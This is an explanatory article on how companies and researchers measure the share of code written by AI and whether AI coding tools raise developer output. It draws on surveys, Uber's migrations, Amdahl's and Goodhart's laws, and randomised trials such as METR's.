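The cheapest method is a survey:

AI share = sum of developers' estimated percentages ÷ number of developers

DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, asks developers every quarter how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (DX, 2026), which covers more than 500 organisations, reports an average estimate of 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% the quarter before. Among daily users of AI tools, the average rose from 24.1% to 30.8%.

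DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gives a preliminary average of 51.9% for the second quarter, nearly double the earlier figure, from more than 400 companies. DX credits better models, command-line agents, company mandates and practice. Some of the rise could also come from the survey covering a different set of companies. The definition may have changed too, since the second-quarter report counts only code that AI generated "without major human rewrites", a condition missing from the earlier description. That condition is unlikely to explain the increase because it should lower the reported share.

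DX treats the answers behind the 51.9% figure as estimates of the "proportion of coding workload delegated to AI tools", not of the share of code. It assumes that people remember how often they gave AI a task more accurately than they know how much code it produced. A developer who gives nine of ten tasks to an agent may well answer 90%, even if the tenth task produced half of the code.

DX also expects developers' answers to be wrong in both directions. Developers may leave out the work of fully autonomous agents, since they weren't there when it happened. They may also exaggerate their AI use if they think their managers reward it. The company plans to compare the answers with an automatic measure.

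Even if every survey answer were accurate, their average wouldn't measure the AI share of code, because each developer counts equally regardless of how much code they merge. Suppose one developer merges 900 lines, 90% of them from AI, and another merges 100 lines, 10% of them from AI. Their answers average 50%, but AI wrote 820 of the 1,000 lines, or 82%.

Other surveys use looser definitions. Sonar, which makes code-checking software, asked about code that AI "generated or significantly assisted". On average, 979 people estimated that such code made up 42% of their own work in 2025, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Everyone in that survey already used AI at work, so the result leaves out developers who would have answered zero. New Relic, a software monitoring company, had researchers ask 200 US managers about their organisations. Two thirds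 chose the range from 51% to 75% for code that AI had generated or significantly refactored, though few are likely to have measured the share.

### Codemods and clean-up at Uber

A lot of code changes at a company like Uber come from neither a person nor an AI, but all of these methods attribute every change to one or the other.

Until recently Uber tested its Java monorepo with JUnit 4, a testing framework whose developers stopped active work in 2021. *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* (Mishra and Vejju, 2026) describes how Uber moved more than 75,000 test classes to JUnit 5 in four months. The migration changed about 1.25 million lines in more than 5,000 pull requests.

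Uber used a codemod built on OpenRewrite, an open-source program that turns each file into a tree recording the code's structure, types and formatting. OpenRewrite applies fixed rules to that tree, such as replacing an old test annotation with its JUnit 5 equivalent, and writes the file back out. Uber's engineers added rules for the company's own testing conventions and made the codemod skip any file containing a pattern it couldn't handle. A script ran the tests after each conversion, and another Uber tool, Shepherd, opened pull requests only for the groups of tests that still passed. The engineers studied the failures, wrote more rules and repeated the process.

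The migration team tried using generative AI to convert several test files at once, but it didn't work, and in the end they used AI only to debug build and test failures. Measured by lines of code, almost none of the migration was AI-generated. An unknown number of the 5,000 pull requests might still qualify under a rule that counts any AI involvement.

A single change of this kind can greatly alter the AI share of lines. Suppose the team in the example also merges one codemod pull request with 5,000 added lines. If the codemod counts as non-AI, the AI share of lines falls from 62.6% to 41.7% (6,260 ÷ 15,000). If it counts as AI because it was automatic, the share rises to 75.1% (11,260 ÷ 15,000). The agent-attributed share of pull requests barely changes, at 69.3% in the first case and 70.3% in the second.

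Splitting the job reverses this. If the same 5,000 lines arrive in 50 pull requests, the line shares stay at 41.7% and 75.1%, but the agent-attributed share of pull requests becomes 46.7% (70 ÷ 150) or 80% (120 ÷ 150). Shepherd splits jobs this way. But the JUnit migration was too small to change Uber's 70% much. Its 5,000 pull requests would be about 2% of the four-month total if Uber's published figure of 65,000 is monthly, as seems likely, or about 0.4% if it is weekly, as Port reports. The migration is also a small part of Uber's automated work, about 14% of the nine million lines that AI Engineer reports for migrations, if Uber includes it in that total.

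Code with no human author isn't necessarily written by AI. Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, most with no human in the loop, according to its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026), and its scripts struggled only when changes became complex. The distinction will also get harder to make, because an engineer can ask an agent to write a codemod, whose few hundred lines of rules can then change a million lines mechanically. It isn't obvious whether the AI should get credit for the few hundred lines or the million.

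Uber's AutoClean already combines AI agents with a rule-based tool, PolyglotPiranha, to remove feature flags that no longer serve any purpose. Uber has automated parts of this job since at least 2020, when it released an earlier tool of the same family, described in *Introducing Piranha* (2020). AutoClean repairs changes that fail Uber's automated tests and puts them through a separate check before the team that owns the code reviews them. According to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026), it has removed more than 16,000 flags and over a million lines, which works out to around 60 lines per flag.

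The usual measures are unreliable for an agent that mostly deletes code. Suppose the original 100 pull requests only add lines, and the team merges ten more from a clean-up agent, each deleting 600 lines and adding 5. The AI share of added lines is 62.8%, almost the same as before, so this measure barely reflects the removal of 6,000 lines of dead code. The AI share of added and deleted lines together is 76.7%. The AI share of net growth (lines added minus lines deleted) is 7.7%, because the agents removed nearly as many lines as they wrote. If the team credits the deletions to fixed rules rather than to the agent, the 76.7% drops to 39.3%.

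### Comparing companies

Google's 75%, announced by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2026, is the best-known share from a large company. The chief executives of Microsoft and Anthropic gave theirs earlier, in conversation. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said at a Meta conference in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in October 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic.

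| Source | Figure | Period | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 75% | April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | Company statement |
| Microsoft | 20–30% | April 2025 | Code in the company's repositories | Chief executive's spoken estimate |
| Anthropic | 90% | October 2025 | Code written at the company | Chief executive's spoken statement |
| DX | 27.4% | First quarter of 2026 | Merged code, more than 500 organisations | Developers' estimates |
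| DX | 51.9% | Second quarter of 2026 | Code without major human rewrites, more than 400 companies | Developers' estimates |
| Sonar | 42% | 2025 | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | Estimates by people who use AI |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking Anthropic first and Microsoft last. Microsoft's figure is a year older than Google's, and AI coding tools changed greatly in that year. Nadella also referred to the code in Microsoft's repositories, which hold decades of old code. An AI share of 20–30% of all that code would be surprisingly high for early 2025, so he probably meant new code. Anthropic sells a coding agent that its own engineers use heavily, so a high share is plausible there, but Amodei didn't explain how his figure was calculated, so it can't be compared with Google's.

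Uber's figure doesn't fit into the table either. Its 70% isn't directly comparable to Google's 75%, because Uber counts pull requests with any attributed agent work, while Google's figure refers to code. The team in the example had an agent-attributed share of 70% and a line share of 62.6%, and a single codemod could move the line share by more than 20 points one way or 12 the other.

Even Google's figures are hard to compare. Chandra and Tabachnyk reported 50% in June 2024. Four months later Google said that AI generated about a quarter of its code, and the share then rose to 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The drop in 2024 probably came from including pasted text in the denominator, since AI use at Google can hardly have halved in one summer. With pasted text included, the share in March 2025 was 28.7%, close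 to the October 2024 figure. Agents neither accept suggestions nor type characters, so if the 75% includes their code, Google must have changed the formula again, and some of the rise since 2024 may come from that change.

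## Why a higher AI share need not mean more output

Even if Uber solved these measurement problems and published an exact AI share, readers couldn't tell from that figure whether its engineers were producing more. They would also need to know how much code was written in total, how much of the engineers' work is coding, and how valuable any extra code was.

### A share has no total

A team writes 100 pull requests a week by hand. A year later it attributes 70% of its pull requests to agents. That share fits very different outcomes:

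| Pull requests a week | Agent-attributed | Written by hand | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 | 24 | −20% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | None |
| 200 | 140 | 60 | +100% |

In all three cases the engineers write fewer pull requests by hand than before. A team that still wrote 100 by hand at a 70% AI share would have a total of about 333 (100 ÷ 0.3). If the total is lower than that, some of the agents' pull requests have replaced hand-written ones.

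*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal data from a mid-sized software company. The share of pull requests with the company's AI label rose from almost zero to about 90%. Over roughly the same period, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the average active developer was making about 40 AI-labelled pull requests a month and 4 others. Roughly 17 of the 40 replaced pull requests that developers used to write without AI, and 23 were additional. The AI share would also have been about 90% if developers had still made only 21 pull requests a month, 19 of them with the AI label.

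Because AI's share of code can rise without an increase in output, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, treats company figures such as Google's 75% as measures of adoption rather than effect. To show that throughput changed, a company would have to publish its number of engineers and its counts of agent-attributed and other merged pull requests for both dates.

### Coding is one stage of the work

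Even if a team writes code much faster, its output may grow only a little. Suppose a set of features takes 100 hours of work, 30 of them spent writing code, and AI halves the coding time. The same features now take 85 hours, so the team can deliver 18% more in 100 hours (100 ÷ 85 = 1.18). If reviewers need 10 extra hours to read the new code, the total rises to 95 hours and the gain falls to 5%. Even if coding took no time and review took no longer than before, the other 70 hours of work would remain, and the gain would be 43%.

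This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If *f* is the share of time spent on one stage, and that stage becomes *s* times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

The speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), however large *s* becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a tool that makes a fifth of the work 20 times faster. The whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster, and even an infinitely fast tool would make it only 1.25 times faster.

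The result depends heavily on *f*, and studies disagree about it because they define coding differently. The most detailed recent figures come from *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past week. Coding new features took about 11% of their time, slightly less than meetings and other communication (12%). Debugging took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. These are self-reports from one company, and only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey. Some may already have been coding faster with AI, which would make the 11% too low as a baseline.

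An earlier Microsoft study, *Today was a Good Day* by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, avoids that problem because it predates AI assistants. It found that developers spent 15% of their time coding, according to *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Russo, Hanel and colleagues, 2021). The later study asked 192 software engineers the same questions in 2020 and found no significant difference for coding. Broader definitions of coding give much higher shares. Bain & Company's *Technology Report* puts writing and testing code at 25–35% of the time from idea to launch. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites research that puts coding at more than 60% of working time, including related activities such as debugging and refactoring.

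| What counts as coding | Share of time | Gain if AI halves it | Gain if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new features (Kumar and colleagues) | 11% | 6% | 12% |
| Coding before AI assistants (Meyer and colleagues) | 15% | 8% | 18% |
| Writing and testing (middle of Bain's range) | 30% | 18% | 43% |
| Coding, debugging and refactoring (*Knowledge Activation*) | 60% | 43% | 150% |

The best-supported range for a tool that only writes code is 11–15%, so the 30 hours in the example are a high estimate. The 60% figure applies only if the tool speeds up debugging and refactoring as much as it speeds up writing code.

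Amdahl's law also assumes that the stages happen one after another and that engineers spend the time they save on more work of the same kind. In practice, an engineer can start a second change while the first waits for review. Changes then pile up at the slowest stage, and average speeds can mislead. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that AI lowers the average time per task but makes very slow tasks more common, which can slow the whole workflow.

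A standard formula from queueing theory shows how this can happen. Suppose one engineer receives an average of seven tasks every ten hours, at random times, and each takes an hour. A task waits 1.2 hours on average before the engineer starts it. With AI, 90% of tasks take 15 minutes, but the other 10% go wrong and take six hours each. The average task takes 17.5% less time, yet the average wait rises to 3.0 hours because other tasks get stuck behind the slow ones. The engineer has more free time than before, but a team that cares about how soon a change reaches users is worse off.

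Economists describe the same limit as a weak link. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate how well extra code can substitute for the human work that turns it into a product. Their estimate, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, means that extra code is of little use without extra human work. If code and human effort start with equal weight in a formula of the type they use, doubling the code while effort stays fixed raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%. They also estimate that AI tools increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30% among more than 100,000 GitHub developers.

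To find out whether work has moved from one stage to another, a company must compare how long its engineers spend on each stage, and how long code changes wait, before and after it adopted the tool.

### When pull requests become cheap

Pull requests used to be a rough guide to value because an engineer who had to spend half a day on a change usually had a reason to think it was worth the time. Agents remove most of that effort, so a pull request is now weaker evidence that anyone needed the change.

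Tibrewal's 500-file renaming is so tedious by hand that an engineer might keep the old name. If an agent does it in 50 pull requests, a team that normally merges 100 a week merges 150 that week. The team's throughput rises by 50% and its AI share goes from zero to 33%, but the renaming gives users nothing new.

Changes that take little effort with an agent are usually worth less than the changes engineers used to make by hand. Suppose a team's usual 100 pull requests are worth ten hours of work each, and agents add another 100 worth one hour each. The number of pull requests doubles, but their total value rises by only 10%. If each new pull request takes 15 minutes to request and 30 minutes to review, the team gains 25 hours. If review takes an hour instead, the team loses 25 hours. The person who requests the change may not notice the loss, because a colleague does the reviewing.

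A company could separate these cases by grouping pull requests by task and by type. If pull requests per task rise while the number of completed features stays the same, most of the growth in pull requests comes from splitting the same work into more of them.

### When the measure becomes a target

In the examples so far, nobody has been trying to raise the AI share. Once managers reward a higher share, it becomes a less reliable measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities.

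A target for AI share is easy to hit. Suppose a company counts every pull request that contains any agent-written code, and a team still writes 30 of its 100 by hand. If the engineers have an agent add a comment to each of those 30, the team's share rises from 70% to 100%, but the software works as before. Engineers can also make the share a worse measure of output without trying to cheat, for example by giving an agent jobs they could do faster themselves. Uber's measure of frequent agent use also became a target for some teams.

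Some companies have set targets for how much AI their engineers use. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) note that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending on AI, and that a Meta employee built a dashboard where colleagues competed to use the most tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for). They tested whether token use tracks output, using five weeks of records from 404 engineers at JetBrains. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users consumed at least 39 times as many tokens as light users. Commits leave out design, research and review, so some of those tokens may have gone to useful work. But a manager who rewards token use would mostly be rewarding how engineers work rather than how much they produce.

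A target doesn't always ruin a measure. The company that He and colleagues studied had told its engineers in June 2025 to double merged pull requests within a year, which gave them an obvious reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers looked for signs of this in four ways:

- Throughput rose little when the company announced the target. It rose when each developer started using AI, and further as they used it more.
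- The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting would have made it smaller.
- Features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, so developers weren't just adding routine changes.
- Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

This is good evidence against simple splitting. The size check is the weakest of the four, because agents can write long changes as easily as short ones and a bigger pull request may just contain wordier code. He and colleagues say that none of the checks measures what the added code accomplishes. Results that nobody had been told to improve, such as features that customers use, would be a better test.

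### Why the gain could be larger

The 43% ceiling applies only if the other 70 hours stay fixed, but agents increasingly do some of that work too. Suppose 40 of those hours are spent on testing, debugging and review, and AI halves both that time and the coding time. The total falls to 65 hours (15 + 20 + 30), and the team delivers 54% more instead of 18% more. If agents did all the coding, testing, debugging and review, the ceiling would be 233%.

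There are signs that this is happening. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a two-round survey of developers, 82% said in the second round that they spent less time writing code. On average, respondents also reported spending less time on every other task in the survey except reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that even human review is no longer worthwhile, since agents can check every change immediately and catch a growing share of faults. It estimates that review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. Removing all of that work would raise output by 11–18% even without faster coding, provided that agents missed no more faults than people do.

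Microsoft has tried using agents for nearly the whole process. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) report that even a tenfold improvement in coding at Microsoft brought only modest overall gains, as Amdahl's law predicts. They therefore built agents that choose what to optimise, try many versions of the code, measure the results and help with review. A team using these agents to make software faster produced 0.35 pull requests per engineer-hour, an estimated 4.7 times the rate of manual work.

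That estimate covers only the 43% of the team's time that went into using the system. The other 57% went into building it and connecting it to more code. Counting all the hours reduces the advantage to about twofold (4.7 × 0.43), although much of the building work should not need repeating. The team also chose tasks with a clear measure of success, such as speed or memory use, and most product features have no such measure. But that choice makes the result more convincing as evidence of value, because the team could measure what each change achieved, with a median improvement of 1.72-fold.

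If agents are reducing the work other than writing code, people should spend fewer hours on testing, debugging and review for each feature they ship, without a rise in production faults.

A second benefit comes from agents that do dull work, as Minion mostly does at Uber. Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on upgrades and clean-up. Agents take over 8 of those hours, and the engineer spends 2 hours reviewing the results. That leaves 36 hours for the product instead of 30, a gain of 20%. The agents' pull requests may be worth little to customers, and the benefit comes from what the engineer does with the extra time. The AI share could understate this benefit, because any extra product code the engineer writes by hand lowers the share.

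The freed time may be worth more than its length suggests. Developers surveyed by Kumar and colleagues wanted to spend 20% of their week on coding and 15% on design, about twice what they actually spent. Those whose week was furthest from their ideal tended to feel less productive, though a bad week could cause both the gap and the feeling. Evidence for this benefit would be engineers spending fewer hours on maintenance and also finishing more product work.

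Faster coding can also lead to projects that nobody would otherwise have started. The computer scientist John Gustafson raised a similar objection to Amdahl's law in 1988, arguing that people with a faster computer often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A team could likewise keep spending 30 of its 100 hours on coding and use the doubled speed to write twice as much. At the old speed, that work would have taken 130 hours (70 + 2 × 30), so the gain is 30% rather than 18%. With coding ten times faster, the gain would be 270%, far above Amdahl's ceiling. These gains assume that the extra code needs no extra design, testing or review, which may be realistic for a prototype or an internal tool but is unlikely for a payment system.

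Engineers do report such projects. Agarwal and colleagues surveyed technical employees at JetBrains about a coding agent, and in 58% of the assessments, employees reported that it had let them complete tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that on an ordinary day he now ships things he wouldn't have attempted a year ago. These projects can distort estimates of time saved. If an engineer uses an agent to build a tool that would have taken 12 hours by hand, but that nobody would otherwise have built, the company saves no time, and the benefit depends on how useful the tool is.

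A company could check its records to see whether it is now building ideas it had rejected or postponed for lack of time, and check usage data to see whether anyone wants them. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in large app stores but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Some of those apps may need more time to attract users.

### What engineers would have done without the tool

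These effects can all occur at once, so a claim about productivity needs a comparison with what the same engineers would have delivered without the tool. Nobody can observe that output directly, and the easiest substitutes for it tend to exaggerate the gain.

Suppose engineers who start using an agent go from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues who don't use it go from 10 to 13. Comparing the users before and after would attribute a 50% rise to the agent. Comparing the two groups at the end would show users producing 131% more than non-users. But the non-users' count also rose by 30%, perhaps because the company sped up its tests. If the users' count would have risen by the same proportion without the agent, it would have reached 26, so the agent's effect is about 15% (30 ÷ 26).

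Uber used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study GitHub Copilot. In the talk DX published, Tibrewal said the simpler comparisons would have greatly overestimated the effect. Uber had met this problem before, when some of its developers moved from the programming language Java to Kotlin. The Kotlin developers had higher throughput than Java developers working on the same code, but the most enthusiastic and productive people may have switched first.

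He and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since early users of AI at their company had been far more productive than other developers before they started. By comparing users with non-users in the same months, they estimated that users' throughput was 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, well below the raw increase of 2.09 times. Even this estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI, so it would be too high if keen developers began working longer hours in the month they adopted the tool. Assigning the tool at random avoids that problem, because keen developers are then equally likely to be in either group.

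Uber's Copilot study counted pull requests, at a time when a single prompt to an AI tool could not yet produce dozens of them. A similar study of the agents behind the 70% figure would have to compare the features engineers delivered with those they would have delivered without agents. It would also have to count Uber's spending on AI as a cost.

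## Controlled experiments and developers' own estimates

In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers randomly choose who works with an AI tool, or which tasks people may use it on. A large difference between the two groups then probably comes from the tool rather than from who chose to use it. In a small trial, one group can still get easier tasks by luck, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit their data. If that range includes both gains and losses, the trial doesn't show whether the tool helps.

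Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) illustrates why random assignment matters. Social scientists who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. Anthropic also gave two months' free access to Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen researchers who had not yet adopted an agent. After six months, they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Part of the early adopters' lead may therefore come from differences between them and other researchers. However, the trial is a weak test of agents because six months is a short time in which to finish a paper and many people in the control group used AI anyway (35% used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given free access).

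### Trials of autocomplete, 2022 to 2024

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the most quoted result about AI and programming. In the spring of 2022, Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. Everyone could see the 12 automated tests the program had to pass, and the fastest earned $160 instead of $20. Among those who finished, Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a saving of 55.8% (95% interval: 21% to 89%).

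The exercise suited Copilot unusually well because it needed no knowledge of existing software, and the public code used to train Copilot's model probably included many similar servers. Four of the slowest programmers, all working without Copilot, took more than five hours, but the result holds when they are excluded. *Dear Diary* (2024) cites a similar experiment at the Australian bank ANZ, where programmers gained 42% on set tasks.

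Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a task closer to their normal work. The engineers had to add a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code, which meant searching Google's codebase, updating the tests and getting them to pass. Half of them could use three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to the surrounding code, and a box for requesting code in plain English. The engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, and the other half took 114.

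That is 16% less time, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. After adjusting for the engineers' seniority, usual coding hours and experience with AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated a 21% saving, but the interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more. The trial is decent evidence that Google's 2024 tools helped with this task, but it leaves the size of the benefit uncertain.

Both trials lasted an afternoon. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues instead followed developers in their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Each company randomly chose which developers got Copilot first, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed every week.

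Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails five months later raised that to 42.5%. Developers who chose to use the tool may have differed from those who didn't, so Cui and colleagues compared everyone who got an offer with everyone who didn't, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on users. Suppose half of the people with an offer use the tool, and the whole group completes 13% more pull requests than the group without an offer. If the offer did nothing for those who ignored it, the gain among users must be 26%. In this example, scaling up also doubles any chance difference between the groups, which is why the trial has such wide intervals despite its size.

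The estimated gains in pull requests were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's is statistically significant. The combined estimate is a 26% gain across 4,867 developers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Accenture also ran another trial, but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. A rough estimate from that trial is a 39% fall, but it is so uncertain that the true effect could be a sizeable gain. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

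A gain of 26% is more than the roughly 18% that even instant coding could add on its own. The true effect may be at the lower end of the interval. Developers may also have spent more of their week coding, or made smaller pull requests. Commits rose by only 14%, so each pull request contained about a tenth fewer commits (1.14 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.90), which is weak evidence that pull requests got smaller. But the estimate for commits is too uncertain to rule out no change.

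### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran its first trial of developer productivity between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real bug fixes and features that the projects needed and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

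The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When the random assignment allowed AI, they could choose not to use it, but they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

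Screen recordings show how the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing what came back. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

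- The developers were too optimistic about when AI would help.
- They knew their projects very well already.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

With 16 developers, the evidence for any one of these causes is thin.

On tasks they had expected to take equally long, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code with AI but took 19% longer. Their lines per hour therefore rose by roughly 24% (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24), so a company that counted lines of code would have seen an improvement even though the developers finished fewer tasks per hour.

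The trial's main weakness is its small size. The developers also recorded their own times, although Becker and colleagues checked many of them against the screen recordings. People who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part, since they would have had to work without it on about half of their tasks. This reluctance was only a possibility in early 2025, but it became the main problem in METR's next trial.

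### The follow-up and the developers who refused

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR began in August 2025. By then many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks.

The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown. If the estimates are right, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take the returning developers 82 minutes with it, down from 119 earlier. METR doesn't take the estimates at face value, because by late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

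Some of them turned down the trial for that reason. Others took part but held back certain tasks, which 30% to 50% of the developers admitted doing. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts that time by 5%. The other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten tasks take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 with AI, a saving of 66%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. But the 36 hours saved on the long tasks are a real saving only if the developer would have done them without AI.

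METR (2026) considers its estimates a likely lower limit on the true speed-up, and only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is. It had cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. It also could no longer rely on the recorded times of developers who ran several agents, because they often worked on something else while an agent was busy.

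### Trials since then

A study can avoid the refusals by letting every participant use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. If the result holds up in a full trial, it is a large gain from a single change of model. However, the pilot didn't compare working with AI to working without it, and its task has an exact score, which most product features lack.

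Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what people learn about the code an agent writes for them. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent that edited the students' files or a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Students with the chatbot had to write most of the code themselves. Students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements.

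Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code, and those who had used the agent did much worse. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, this time with only the chatbot. The agent group did a little better, but they had started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit tended to understand the least. The students used GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, and a stronger agent could probably have added the features alone. Poor understanding would still matter at a company where people have to approve the code agents write.

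These newer trials don't replace METR's follow-up, because it comes closest to testing what an executive would want to know, which is whether professional developers get more done with agents than without them. However, the developers' refusals damaged that comparison.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | AI tool | Participants | What the researchers measured | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
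| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Autocomplete | 95 freelancers | Time on a set exercise | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Autocomplete | 4,867 company developers | Completed pull requests | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Autocomplete and code requests | 96 Google engineers | Time on a set task | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Chat and early agents | 16 open-source developers | Time on their own tasks | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
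| METR, from August 2025 | Coding agents | 10 returning developers | Time on their own tasks | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | Coding agents | 47 new developers | Time on their own tasks | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

Familiarity with the code probably explains much of the contrast between the first METR trial and the earlier ones. The freelancers started almost from scratch, and the Google engineers were new to the files they had to change. METR's developers often knew where a fix belonged, and explaining a problem to an AI can take longer than typing a two-line fix. They also lost more time with AI on the tasks they knew best. Uber's engineers work in large, old codebases too, but they have nearly 3,000 services between them, and an engineer who changes another team's service is in much the same position as the Google engineers.

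The evidence on seniority is less consistent. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers at Microsoft, who were also more likely to adopt Copilot. Peng and colleagues saw the same tendency, but it was not quite statistically significant. At Google, senior engineers were faster in general, but AI did not clearly help them more or less than others. Senior developers usually know their code better, so familiarity could explain some of the apparent effect of seniority.

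Task size matters because an engineer has to write instructions and check the result even for a small job. If that takes 15 minutes, AI can't save time on a 10-minute fix, but it may save most of a day on a large one. In 2025, Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of no more than two hours, which limited how much time AI could save. In the follow-up, developers were tempted to hold back the big tasks.

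The tools also changed quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the agent in METR's first trial had limited abilities and that developers steered it step by step instead of letting it work alone. The ten returning developers provide the best evidence that newer tools helped, because the estimate moved from 19% slower to 18% faster with the same people. Their choice of tasks also changed, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

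Time per task and the number of pull requests are different outcomes. METR's developers described their tasks before each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they could not make AI look better by splitting one task into three. Splitting tasks can raise a count of pull requests. But that count also includes extra work that people take on because AI has made it easy, which a trial with a fixed list of tasks leaves out.

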